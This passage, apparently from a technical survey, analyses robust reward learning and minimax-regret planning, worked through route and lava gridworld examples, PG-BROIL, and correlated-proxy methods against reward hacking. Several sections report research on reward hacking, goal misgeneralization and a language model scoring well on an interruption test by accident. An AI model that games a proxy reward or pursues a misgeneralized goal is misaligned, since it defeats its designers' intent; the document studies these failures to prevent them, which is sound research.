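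Feedback can be useful for one purpose but not another. Suppose we want to estimate how much better the short route is, rather than choose a route. The difference is 0.8 + 2u, which lies between −0.2 and 0.8. The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.3, which could be wrong by up to 0.5. If the range were 0.1 to 1.1, the estimate would be just as uncertain, but the short route would always be better, so choosing it would give a regret of 0.

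Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, solves this estimation problem. The difference between two fixed policies is linear in the reward, so the algorithm only needs to find the largest and smallest differences over the consistent set, and each is a convex problem. In their demonstration, a simulated Alice likes balls, squares and triangles on a road to different degrees, and gives six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons. Given this feedback, the difference between two policies could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returned 0.2, with an uninformativeness of 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary consistent reward, as most reward-learning methods do, could have given an error of 1.64. The actual error of 0.19 was far below the guaranteed maximum of 0.82. This is common with worst-case bounds, and is a reason not to set the tolerance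 too strictly.

A low minimax regret is only as trustworthy as the reward set used to compute it. If a designer assumes that u can't be below −0.3, the short route has a regret of 0, so under the test the robot goes without asking. But if the unseen cells are worth −10 each, the robot loses 19.2 compared with the long route. So before the robot first encounters new terrain, it makes sense to ask about the limits on the rewards as well as the values between them.

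Sometimes the answer arrives just before the trip, too late to plan or get a new policy approved. Lutz and colleagues therefore prepare a small set of policies in advance and pick one once the facts are known. In the route example, two policies are enough to bring regret to zero. In their benchmarks, adding the second policy always reduced regret the most.

Engelen and colleagues prepare such sets too. In their model of data-centre cooling, the estimated worst-case regret fell from 14.28 with one policy to 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. But nobody tells their system which environment it is in, so it tries the policies and compares the returns. With ten policies, only about half the runs had identified the best one after 10,000 trials, although by then the recommended policy was nearly as good. Trying out policies is suitable for a cooling system, which can measure its own performance, but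 not for a robot at the edge of a lava field.

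## Training robust policies when exact planning is out of reach

The methods so far rely on an MDP solver that returns the best policy for a given reward. Value iteration does this by updating a value for every state, which is impossible when a state includes the exact angle of a pole or the positions of a hundred cars. In such problems, reinforcement learning replaces the solver. It repeatedly runs a policy in a simulator and adjusts it to raise the reward. The resulting policy may be good, but nobody knows how far it is from the best one.

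Without exact planning, a program can still compute the lower bound from the earlier guarantee, but not a reliable upper bound. For the lower bound, it runs the finished policy many times, estimates its feature counts μ, and minimises w·μ over the consistent reward set. Apart from sampling error, this gives the policy's worst-case value. The upper bound requires the best value that any policy could achieve against the opponent's average weights, which training may not find. In the earlier choice between two routes, suppose the learner never discovers the long one. It takes the short route in every round, the opponent keeps u at −0.5, and both bounds come out at −1.4. The program then reports that the short route is optimal, although the long route guarantees −1.2.

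An imperfect solver can also accept rewards that the expert's behaviour should rule out. This error is less dangerous because a larger reward set only makes the agent more cautious.

### The cart and its two blocks

The cart-pole test by Huang and colleagues shows what can still work without exact planning. A cart balances a pole on a track where the reward is unknown in two blocks, the left from −1.2 to 0 and the right from 0.6 to 1.8. Each step of balancing earns 1, and a run succeeds if the pole stays up for 500 steps. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from stored experience, so the earlier guarantees for approximate solvers don't apply.

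Huang and colleagues accepted an expert policy only if it reached a target average reward over 100 consecutive runs with fewer than five failures. Expert A, trained with only the left block, which gave −2 per step, had a target of more than 400 and scored more than 450. Expert B, trained with only the right block, which gave +2 per step, scored more than 1,000. If a run lasts 500 steps, B must have spent over half of them on the block.

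The second expert, B, changed the result by showing that the right block wasn't very bad, without having to show that it was good. Expert A's track has no right block, so A's behaviour leaves the block's worst-case weight, w, at whatever lower limit the designer chose. At a limit of −1, a step on the block would cancel the reward for balancing. Suppose that B spends 250 steps on the block and may fall short of the best policy by up to 50 per run, without discounting. A cart that balanced elsewhere would earn 500, so B's behaviour is consistent only if 250w ≥ −50, which means w is at least −0.2. Even in the worst case, each step on the block now reduces the reward by only 0.2.

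The wider range of movement with both experts fits this account, but a plot of the cart's positions can't show how close either policy came to the maxmin value.

### From a linear program to a policy gradient

Follow-the-perturbed-leader needs a complete training run in every round, which soon becomes expensive. A cheaper approach is to draw a fixed list of possible rewards and train one policy against all of them at once. Brown and colleagues began with the exact version, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), which maximises the blend of the average and the worst fraction q described earlier. Let p_i be the probability of sampled reward w_i. The program solves:

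- maximise λ Σ p_i w_i·μ + (1 − λ)(σ − Σ p_i z_i / q)
- subject to z_i ≥ σ − w_i·μ and z_i ≥ 0 for every sample,
- and the flow condition on visitation frequencies.

The variable z_i measures how far the policy's value under sample *i* falls below the threshold σ. The problem is linear, and Brown and colleagues report solving cases with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. But the flow condition requires a list of states and known transition probabilities.

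*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* removes both requirements. A policy gradient method changes the parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, so that actions with better-than-expected results become more likely. The robust version, PG-BROIL, repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score the same trajectories under every sampled reward, which gives the policy's value v_i for each.
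3. Find the threshold σ by trying each v_i in the formula for the worst fraction.
4. Give sample *i* the weight p_i(λ + (1 − λ)/q) if v_i ≤ σ, and p_i λ otherwise.
5. Take an ordinary policy gradient step with the samples weighted in this way.

The extra work is all in the scoring. The simulator runs no more often than it would for a single reward.

One experiment shows the effect of the weights on a simulated robot that moves towards a goal, with a grey region of uncertain reward in between. Each step in the region gives −500 or −40 with a probability of 5% each, 0 with 20%, 40 with 30% and 50 with 40%. The average is +5, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives straight through. (The printed formula subtracts these numbers, but the text treats positive ones as a bonus.) Suppose q is 10% and λ is 0.5. While the policy still crosses the region, the two negative cases make up the tail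 and get a weight of 0.275 each, and the other three get 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. Training therefore adjusts the policy as if each step in the region were worth −132.5.

In the experiment, the robot cut through the region at high values of λ, avoided it partly at 0.45 and almost entirely at low values. At λ = 0, however, the trained policy was worse than the one for λ = 0.2, both on average and in the tail. An exact solver couldn't have produced this result, because its policy for λ = 0 would have the best tail of all. The paper suggests that the abrupt cutoff in step 4 may be the cause. The formula does behave oddly there when no recorded run enters the grey region. All five values are then equal, every sample counts as part of the tail, and at λ = 0 the basic update becomes ten times as large.

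Two other experiments used human judgements. In the first, a person steered a robot that picks up rubbish in a white area with a grey border, and compared three pairs of runs. In the second, a robot arm had to reach a target. The arm never entered a marked region in the five comparisons used for training, but in testing that region was sometimes in its way. The table gives averages per run.

| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Arm: steps in unknown region | Arm: steps at target |
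|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| Adversarial imitation | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Risk-averse adversarial imitation | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

In the arm test, the comparisons contained no information about the marked region, so its sampled weights ranged from −1 to 1. Both the average and the most likely weight happened to be positive, so the policies trained on those values entered the region. PG-BROIL hedged against the negative samples and avoided it. Each result comes from only three training runs, and the gap between 102.0 and 94.5 steps at the target is small compared with standard deviations of 60 to 70. The difference in steps through the unknown region is larger relative to its average, but it also varied widely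 between runs.

In the rubbish test, caution made the robot more active. All three comparisons were consistent with white ground being good in itself, and the average reward gave it about as much weight as picking up rubbish, so a robot could score well under that reward by standing on white ground. Many of the sampled rewards gave white ground a negative weight, so a policy that also had to do well under those had to collect rubbish. The figures for this test use the best λ (0.8), which a designer who didn't know the true reward couldn't identify from the results.

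### A worst case as a penalty

For some reward sets, sampling rewards is unnecessary because a formula gives the opponent's best move, and training against the opponent is the same as training with an added penalty. In the earlier result of Gadot and colleagues, which has a short derivation, the penalty is on the length of the vector of visitation frequencies.

Let R₀ be the known reward and let the opponent add a change *d* whose Euclidean length is at most *a*. A policy with visitation frequencies *f* is then worth

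f·(R₀ + d) = f·R₀ + f·d.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, f·d can't be lower than −a‖f‖. The opponent reaches this limit by choosing d = −a f/‖f‖, which lowers each reward in proportion to how often the policy collects it. For example, if *a* is 1 and a policy visits one cell 3 times and another 4 times, the opponent lowers the first reward by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. The policy loses 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, the length of the vector (3, 4).

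The shape of the set determines the penalty:

| Limit on the opponent | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Each reward may fall by up to *a* | *a* × total visits |
| The change has Euclidean length up to *a* | *a* × ‖f‖ |
| The absolute changes sum to at most *a* | *a* × the largest single frequency |

If no run ever ends, total discounted visits are 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so the first penalty subtracts the same amount from every policy and doesn't change their ranking.

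None of these penalties treats unseen cells differently from familiar ones. The Euclidean penalty, for example, discourages repeated visits to any cell, familiar or unseen. Suppose there is no discounting, and one route visits ten familiar cells once each, while another visits eight familiar cells and one unseen cell once each. The penalty is 3.16*a* for the first route and 3*a* for the second, so the route with the unseen cell gets the smaller penalty.

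To make the penalty reflect evidence, we can give the opponent less freedom where there is more data. Let m(s,a) be the frequency with which some trusted reference policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and scale both *m* and *f* so that they sum to 1. If the limit is now Σ m d² ≤ a², the same derivation gives a penalty of

a √(Σ f²/m).

An action that both policies take 10% of the time adds 0.1 to the sum. If the reference policy takes it only 1% of the time, the action adds 1, and if the reference policy never takes it, the penalty is infinite.

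### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Penalties of this kind are now used against reward hacking, where a policy scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true one. In 2025, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed a definition of reward hacking that needs only one number, the correlation *r* between the two rewards over the situations a reference policy visits. Their method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy.

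Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead maximise the worst value over all rewards with that correlation. They solve the opponent's problem with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter way to the same formula. Rescale the proxy P and the true reward R so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Every reward with correlation *r* then has the form

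R = rP + √(1 − r²) N,

where N also has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with P. The opponent can choose only N. It makes N lowest where the new policy goes more often than the reference policy does, after subtracting whatever the proxy accounts for. With E[P] as the new policy's average proxy reward, the worst case is

r E[P] − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − E[P]²),

where χ² = Σ f²/m − 1 is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the two policies' visits differ.

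Suppose the reference policy spends a quarter of its time on gravel, half on dirt and a quarter on grass, and the rescaled proxy rewards for these are 1.41, 0 and −1.41. Then *N* must be either (1, −1, 1) or (−1, 1, −1). A policy that stays on gravel has an average proxy reward of 1.41, but for *r* = 0.4 its worst true value is −0.35, below the reference policy's value of 0. If the policy splits its time equally between gravel and dirt, *N* cancels out and the worst true value is 0.28. Staying on gravel has the higher worst-case value only when *r* exceeds 0.82.

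ORPO doesn't multiply the proxy by *r*, and its penalty uses χ² without subtracting E[P]², so the penalty also applies to departures that the proxy justifies. In the same example with r = 0.75, ORPO's objective is highest at about three quarters gravel. That division guarantees 0.46, compared with 0.53 for the equal division.

The correlation does not constrain the reward of terrain that the reference policy never visits. The opponent can make that reward arbitrarily low (that is, the lower limit on ℓ is minus infinity), so the formula rules out every policy that goes there. Liu and colleagues therefore prove that their objective is a lower bound on the improvement over the reference policy only for policies that stay where the reference policy has been.

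In large problems, even this prohibition is approximate. Nobody can list the frequencies, so Liu and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two policies' actions apart and convert its output into an estimate of f/m. By their analysis, the estimation error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. They also found that ORPO's original code trained this classifier too little, so ORPO's policies still entered regions that should have carried a huge penalty. Training the classifier for longer reduced these visits and improved ORPO's worst case without changing its objective.

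They tested the methods on five simulated problems: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a gridworld about watering tomatoes, and language-model training. In the traffic problem, the proxy rewards vehicle speed, while the true reward concerns commuting time. In the pandemic problem, the proxy leaves out political cost. Their maxmin policies had better worst-case values than ORPO's and remained competitive on the true reward. The better worst-case values are partly to be expected, since their method optimises that measure. When a trajectory entered territory unknown to the reference policy, they excluded it from the measure and reported the amount of such territory separately.

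A second test is more informative because it covers more than the worst reward. For the traffic and pandemic problems, it scored the finished policies on 1,000 sampled reward functions at each of several correlations. The maxmin policies had higher average scores and lower variance than ORPO's over a wide range of correlations. A variant that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features did best at some correlations, but did worse when the true reward used features missing from its list. This variant also returns the worst-case weights, which show a designer where the proxy is most vulnerable.

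In the language-model test, Liu and colleagues used a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward. They compared their method with an ensemble of reward models, the approach studied in *Helping or Herding?*. The ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy's true reward, and its worst-case value was lower than the maxmin policy's. This is encouraging, but the "true" reward was a model's score rather than a person's judgement, and the proxy was tiny by 2026 standards.

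All of this depends on *r*, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each problem and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing. They point out that ORPO's procedure chooses *r* using the true reward, which a designer couldn't do in practice.

### Searching for the layouts where the policy fails

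Another kind of training keeps the reward fixed and lets the opponent choose the map. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a maze in which a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. In nearly all training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much as going to the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, a policy that has learned to go to the corner still navigates well but ends up in the wrong place, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

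Their first theorem concerns training for the best average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training mazes have the cheese somewhere other than the corner. Always going to the corner then lowers the average return by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best average may stop at this policy. In use, every maze might have the cheese elsewhere, and the same policy could then lose nearly all the available return. The theorem shows only that this can happen, since it doesn't model which nearly optimal policies training tends to find.

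The second theorem concerns minimax regret, where the opponent chooses the mix of mazes. A policy within 0.02 of the optimum for this criterion is also within 0.02 of the best policy on every mix in the allowed set. This holds because the policy observes which maze it is in, so one policy can be best in every maze and the lowest achievable regret is zero. A nearly optimal policy must therefore have almost no regret in any maze, including the rare ones.

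Alice's robot can see the map but not the reward weight of lava, so it has to use the same policy whether lava is harmless or deadly, and no policy has zero regret in both cases. In the example with two routes, the lowest maximum regret any policy could achieve was 0.16. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result for partly hidden environments also allows for regret that no policy can avoid.

The experiments compare two ways of choosing training mazes. Domain randomisation draws them from a fixed distribution. Regret-based environment design stores mazes in which the current policy seems to fall furthest short of the best possible return, and trains on those more often. Prioritised level replay, one such method, can only reuse mazes that have already come up. ACCEL, another, also makes small edits to stored mazes.

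When the cheese was usually in the corner, domain randomisation misgeneralised until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares. In a second task, where the cheese was usually on a dish, domain randomisation needed about 1% of the mazes to be exceptions. Training domain randomisation for 1,500 million steps instead of 200 million helped a little, but at the lowest shares it still did worse than most regret-based methods after 200 million. Longer training therefore didn't fully make up for a worse choice of mazes, although the regret-based methods took about twice as much computing time per run.

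Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which is unknown without an exact solver. The usual estimate uses the highest return achieved in each maze during training. In a third task, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and the rare mazes have many keys and few chests. The policy seldom achieved a high return in those mazes, so their estimated regret was too low, and ACCEL trained on them too little and did worse than domain randomisation. When the exact best return was computed by checking 21,600 possible collection orders for each maze, ACCEL worked at every positive share of rare mazes tested, down to 0.001%. This check is feasible for small mazes but not for most problems that need reinforcement learning.

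If the training distribution contained no mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the methods failed, except that ACCEL succeeded when its edits could move the cheese.

These results cover situations that are rare in training, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that once the opponent finds a rare maze, the program can read the true reward there. In their mazes, cheese is worth 1 wherever it lies. An opponent could place lava in front of Alice's robot in a thousand simulated maps, but the simulator would still need a number for ℓ. If that number were zero because nobody had filled it in, training would produce a robot that reliably crosses lava. Drawing ℓ at random for each map and hiding it from the robot would avoid this, but the unavoidable regret would return and someone would again have to choose the range. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave uncertain rewards in rare situations to future work.

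They also tried maximin value in place of regret, so that the opponent looked for mazes with the lowest return. The easiest way to get the lowest return, 0, is to wall off the cheese. For most training distributions, around 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. The mouse earns nothing in an unsolvable maze whatever it does, so the program learns nothing from it. The trained policies did badly even in ordinary mazes.

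Better optimisation wouldn't remove the problem. Under maxmin, the opponent can choose an unsolvable maze, where all policies do equally badly, just as it could choose the all-zero reward when it picked the weights. A mouse that never moves is then as good as any other. Minimising regret again avoids this, because every policy has a regret of 0 in an unsolvable maze, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one.

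## Testing against simple baselines in gridworlds

A gridworld is small enough for a program to compute the true value of every policy it tests, which makes it good for checking whether a robust method does better than a crude rule. The two best-known tests with unseen terrain date from 2017 and 2018. Both compare a cautious planner with one that takes no precautions, but neither includes the simplest cautious rule.

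### The fifth terrain

In the 2018 test by Huang and colleagues, the demonstration map is 10 by 10 and has four terrain types, each covering a quarter of the cells. For the published results, the terrain weights are −0.5, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.1, the target gives 10, and the expert follows the best policy for these weights. The agent knows this policy but not the weights. It derives the set of rewards consistent with this policy, using ε = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.95. It then uses follow-the-perturbed-leader to compute a maxmin policy for a 50 by 50 map. This map has five terrain types, each covering a fifth of the cells, and one of them is new to the expert.

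The baseline is an ordinary planner that uses the exact weights of the four familiar terrains and draws the weight of the fifth at random between −1 and 0. Over 100 runs, all with the same expert policy, the maxmin policy never crossed the fifth terrain, whereas the baseline sometimes did. On the other four terrains, the maxmin policy divided its time much as the expert had.

In a second version, every move has a 10% chance of going in a random direction. The maxmin policy then stays further away from the fifth terrain but still enters it occasionally, less often than the baseline does. Some of these entries are accidental. If all four directions are equally likely, a robot driving alongside the fifth terrain has a 2.5% chance of slipping onto it at each step, or about 22% over ten steps. It would help to count intended moves into unseen cells separately.

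On a smaller map, the maxmin policy used two different routes. In a workshop version of the paper, Huang and colleagues attribute this to an adversary choosing the rewards. That may be right, since mixing routes can raise the worst case when the known weights restrict each other. But two equally good routes, or leftover noise from the algorithm, would produce the same result.

### The worst value as a one-line rule

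The random baseline is weak. It draws a weight above −0.1 in 10% of runs, which makes the fifth terrain the best ground on the map, and a weight below −0.5 in half of the runs, which makes it the worst. A designer who knew that a terrain was new would be unlikely to choose its weight this way. Even the midpoint of the range, −0.5, would put the fifth terrain level with the worst of the others.

A stronger baseline, which needs one line of code, is to give unseen terrain the lowest allowed weight and plan once. The maxmin planner already treats the fifth terrain as if its weight were the lower limit, −1, because the demonstration doesn't constrain it. An ordinary planner with −1 for the fifth terrain and the four known weights should avoid that terrain about as well. This prediction is derived from the shape of the consistent set, and Huang and colleagues didn't run the comparison. The baseline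 takes one planning run, while their experiment used 5,000 rounds.

The rule should even do better than maxmin when the expert's route is one of the shortest on the demonstration map. Suppose each terrain weight can fall to −1 and the target's weight is fixed at 10. A weight of −1 for all five terrains then fits the demonstration perfectly, so every shortest route is a maxmin route, even one that crosses the fifth terrain, as in the six-cell grid with unknown weights for dirt and grass. A single detour by the expert prevents this. On an 18-step trip from corner to corner, two extra steps would lose 1.16 under that reward, which is more than ε allows. The expert in the published test presumably made such detours, since the maxmin policy did avoid the fifth terrain. A planner that already has the four weights doesn't depend on the expert's detours.

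A conference reviewer asked Huang and colleagues how their method would compare experimentally with Syed and Schapire's apprenticeship learning. They replied in the published paper that a direct comparison isn't possible, because someone would first have to assign a reward to the unknown feature, and that reward could be wrong. But maxmin has the same weakness, since someone has to choose the lower limit.

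Another problem is that the baseline uses the exact values of the four familiar weights, so it can't make mistakes about familiar terrain. Maxmin planning is supposed to protect against those mistakes as well, so the experiment couldn't show the full method's main advantage over the one-line rule.

### Which maps stayed in the test

Huang and colleagues kept only maps where the agent can reach the target under every consistent reward. This filter makes the test easier to interpret but also removes some of the harder cases.

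If a run ends at the target, a robot that stays forever on ground worth more than 0.5 per step collects more than 10 and has no reason to leave. If the fifth terrain's weight could be as high as 1, as the theory allows, almost every map would fail the filter, so the experiment must have used a lower maximum weight, a different rule for ending runs or a looser check.

The filter also favours short trips. Discounting shrinks the target's reward of 10 to 0.07 for a robot starting in the opposite corner of the 50 by 50 map, 98 steps away. Under the true weights, a robot that waits forever on the best ground loses only 2, so a route with a penalty of 0.2 per cell is worth taking only if it has fewer than 38 steps. The large map is therefore a less demanding test of long-range planning than one might expect from its size.

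Even for maps that pass the filter, the true crossing rate could be as high as 3% after 100 runs without a crossing, at the 95% confidence level and assuming the runs are independent. All the runs also share one expert and one set of weights, so they are weak evidence of how the method would do with others. Another reviewer complained to Huang and colleagues that missing details made the results impossible to replicate. The published version gives most of the settings but not where the robot starts or how many maps failed the filter.

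### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare two robots in a test environment called Lavaland. One robot takes Alice's proxy reward literally, and the other combines inverse reward design with worst-case planning. Alice's training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Neighbouring cells tend to have the same terrain, so lava comes in patches. The measure is the share of runs in which the robot touches lava.

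The test has four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot perceives | How the proxy scores lava |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator per terrain, including lava | By a weight that had no effect in training |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors, to which lava looks like grass and like the target | By whichever sensor the proxy relies on |
| Raw observations | 50 noisy readings per cell | By a linear formula fitted to dirt, grass and target |
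| Classifier | A label: dirt, grass or target | As whichever label the classifier picks |

In the first two conditions, the cautious robot touched lava much less often than the literal one. The pattern was similar with raw observations. With a classifier, both robots did worse. A single lava cell mislabeled as "target" can lead the planner to route the robot into lava. If the classifier mislabels 5% of lava cells this way, a map with 20 lava cells has a 64% chance of containing at least one mislabeled cell.

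The literal robot reasonably represents what would happen if nobody thought about the problem, so Lavaland is good evidence that the problem is real. But as a competitor, it has the same flaw as the random baseline. In the first two conditions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the proxy reward at random, which presumably gave lava a random weight too. They had also chosen the cautious planner's settings in an internal comparison on those two kinds of map, while the literal robot had nothing to tune.

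The measure itself favours caution. A robot that never leaves its starting cell never touches lava, and it would get a perfect score.

In the first condition, the one-line rule should again do as well as the full method. In the other three, the rule first needs a way to recognise that a cell is new. With raw observations, a simple outlier detector might be enough. Suppose the 50 readings are independent, each has a standard deviation of 1, and lava shifts each of them by 1 from the nearest familiar terrain. The squared distance from that terrain's average then has a mean of 50 for familiar cells and 100 for lava. A detector that flags everything above 75 would catch more than 90% of lava cells and wrongly flag about 1% of familiar ones. The planner could give every flagged cell the lowest allowed value. Comparing inverse reward design with this baseline would be much more informative than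 comparing it with the literal robot. The detector would work poorly if lava differed from dirt in only two or three readings, and a method that reasons about rewards might do better there.

### Obstacles on the road and unfamiliar plants

Later gridworld experiments compare cautious policies with a learner that extrapolates, a more realistic baseline than a random weight. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, built a small driving task. The car earns 1 for each space it advances and loses 2 for each space in a ditch. The penalty for hitting an obstacle is twice the car's speed. Obstacles appear only in the ditches during training, but also on the road in the test.

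The program trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards from the same training data. Their predictions are similar in familiar situations but may differ for an obstacle on the road. The *k*-of-*N* method repeatedly draws *N* of these networks and improves the policy for the *k* of them under which it does worst. For a large *N*, this is close to CVaR with q = *k*/*N*. The more cautious policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speed. The policies without caution almost always drove at full speed, because the average network had learned to predict higher rewards for driving faster.

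The ensemble's caution depends on the training data, though. In a companion task, a program had to either label an image or ask for help, which earned a small guaranteed reward. With networks trained on only 1% of the training images, lowering *k* didn't make the program ask for help more often on unfamiliar images, because the networks hadn't yet learned that asking always earns the same reward. The one-line rule doesn't need to learn this, but someone has to specify which inputs are new.

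More recently, *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) used plants instead of lava. A robot on a 10 by 10 grid earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one or a cactus. It observes rewards only in the left half of the room. The right half also contains plant types that never appear on the left. Three numbers encode each type: (1, 1, 0) for an ordinary plant and (0, 1, 1) for a cactus.

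A robot that relied on a single learned reward model watered the new type (1, 0, 0) about four times per run, roughly as often as ordinary plants. This code is the exact opposite of the cactus code, so the model seems to have assigned an especially high reward to watering this type. The 5-of-10 and 1-of-10 policies watered it about a fifth as often, though they watered ordinary plants more often than the single-model robot did. The evidence is noisy, since even with 30 training runs, the 95% interval for the single-model robot's four waterings is 0.8 to 8.0.

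Nobody defined the true reward for watering the new plants, so the test can't establish whether the cautious robots were right to leave them alone. A robot banned from watering new types would have scored zero on this measure, beating every other policy. Another experiment in the same work shows the drawback of a broader ban on acting wherever rewards are invisible. When both halves contained only ordinary plants, the plain reward model watered them properly on both sides, although it had seen rewards on only one. The broader ban would have left half the plants to dry out.

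Mohammedalamen and Bowling also tried two simple ways of handling missing rewards, in a version where the robot can choose to see its reward at a penalty of 0.2 per step. One treats a missing reward as zero, and the other ignores steps without a visible reward. With the first rule, the robot kept viewing its reward all the time, probably because an unobserved watering counted as 0 and an observed one as 0.8. With the second, it viewed its reward whenever it watered a plant. With the learned reward model, it soon stopped viewing its reward, which is the best policy. The published comparison on new plants didn't include these two rules or the worst-value rule.

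### Lava that the agent already knows

The lava task in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is similar, but it changes the layout rather than adding a state with unknown reward. An agent learns to cross a lava lake over a bridge, and in the test the bridge has moved up or down by one cell. Lava was present in training, so its reward is known and the worst-value rule doesn't help. The two suggested solutions are to watch where the lava is and react to it, or to choose a path that stays as far from it as possible.

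In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models this task as a grid of text symbols. The prompt listed the available actions but contained no goal, rewards or safety rules. The highest possible score is about 40. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini averaged about −35 and −34, Qwen3-235B-Instruct −55 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking −7. All four models date from 2025, so current models may score differently.

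The mistakes had little to do with rewards. GPT-5-mini recognised the letter L as lava and on one run went around it to the goal. On another, it mistook its column and moved up into the lava. The models had clearly learned from human writing that lava is bad, so a test of how they treat unknown rewards would need symbols and names that reveal nothing about the terrain.

Çağatan and Zhao also found a case where a good safety score was an accident. In a task about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored near the maximum because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked onto it. A low count of lava crossings could also be accidental, so it makes sense to look at some of the routes as well as the totals.

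### A fairer comparison

A test of what robust planning adds should give every rule the same information about familiar terrain and run them all on the same maps. It also helps to change one thing at a time. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this on a 30 by 30 grid, altering only one component of the environment in each experiment. Its design also works for a robot that never observes the reward, but its results don't carry over because its agents continue to learn after the change. The 2018 test changed the map size and the terrain mix at the same time as it introduced the fifth terrain.

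Four simple rules would be reasonable baselines. The first assigns unseen terrain the worst allowed value, and the second assigns it the average. The third bans unseen terrain and keeps the robot where it is if no other route exists. The fourth assigns a random value, as in the 2018 test, to measure how much better the others are than a guess. The maps should include harmful, neutral and good unseen terrain, and some should have no route that avoids it.

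In a version simple enough to work out by hand, the target is worth 10, each dirt cell is worth −0.1, parking is worth 0, and there is no discounting. The weight u of each unseen cell could be anything from −1 to 1. On the first three maps, the robot can cross 12 dirt cells for a total of 8.8, or 4 dirt cells and 2 unseen ones for a total of 9.6 + 2u. On the fourth map, it can cross 14 dirt cells and 1 unseen one for a total of 8.6 + u, or 2 dirt cells and 4 unseen ones for a total of 9.8 + 4u. On every map, the route with more unseen cells is better if u is above −0.4.

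The worst-value rule plans with −1 and therefore always takes the route with fewer unseen cells. The average-value rule plans with 0 and takes the other. The random rule draws a number above −0.4 with probability 0.7. The table gives the true value of each rule's choice, with decision regret in brackets:

| Rule | Harmful (u = −1) | Neutral (u = −0.1) | Good (u = 1) | Unavoidable (u = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
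| Worst value | 8.8 (0) | 8.8 (0.6) | 8.8 (2.8) | 7.6 (0) |
| Average value | 7.6 (1.2) | 9.4 (0) | 11.6 (0) | 5.8 (1.8) |
| Ban | 8.8 (0) | 8.8 (0.6) | 8.8 (2.8) | 0 (7.6) |
| Random value | 7.96 (0.84) | 9.22 (0.18) | 10.76 (0.84) | 6.34 (1.26) |

The worst-value rule and the ban make no crossings on the first three maps, like the maxmin policy in 2018, so they tie for first if we count only crossings. If we average the true values over those maps, the worst-value rule earns 8.8, less than even the random rule's 9.31. Which result seems relevant depends on how often unseen terrain is harmful. With only harmful and neutral maps, the worst-value rule earns more on average than the average-value rule if more than a third of the maps are harmful. Anyone running the test should report each kind of map separately, because otherwise the choice of maps determines which rule wins.

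On the fourth map, the ban and the worst-value rule choose differently. The ban leaves the robot parked and gives up 7.6, while the worst-value rule drives across one unseen cell. If the assumed limit is wrong and the true weight is −10, the drive ends up with −1.4, and parking would have been better. A few maps with weights outside the assumed range would show how each rule fails when the designer's guess is bad.

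A reader can't tell from true value and the number of unseen cells crossed whether the robot reached the target. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) reports, for a small lava grid, both the share of maps on which the agent reaches the goal and the share on which it enters the lava. In the remaining runs it ran out of time, so an agent that avoids lava by dithering is easy to spot. A full comparison would report both shares alongside true value, regret and crossings.

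### Where the full method should win

In the table, the weight of dirt is known, so full maxmin planning makes the same choices as the worst-value rule. The full method can do better only when the familiar weights are uncertain and restrict each other.

Suppose gravel and sand each have a weight between −0.5 and 0. On the training map, a perfect expert drove over one cell of each instead of taking a road with a total reward of −0.6, so the two weights must add up to at least −0.6. On the new map, the robot can cross four gravel cells, four sand cells, two of each, or three cells of unseen terrain whose weight could be as low as −1.

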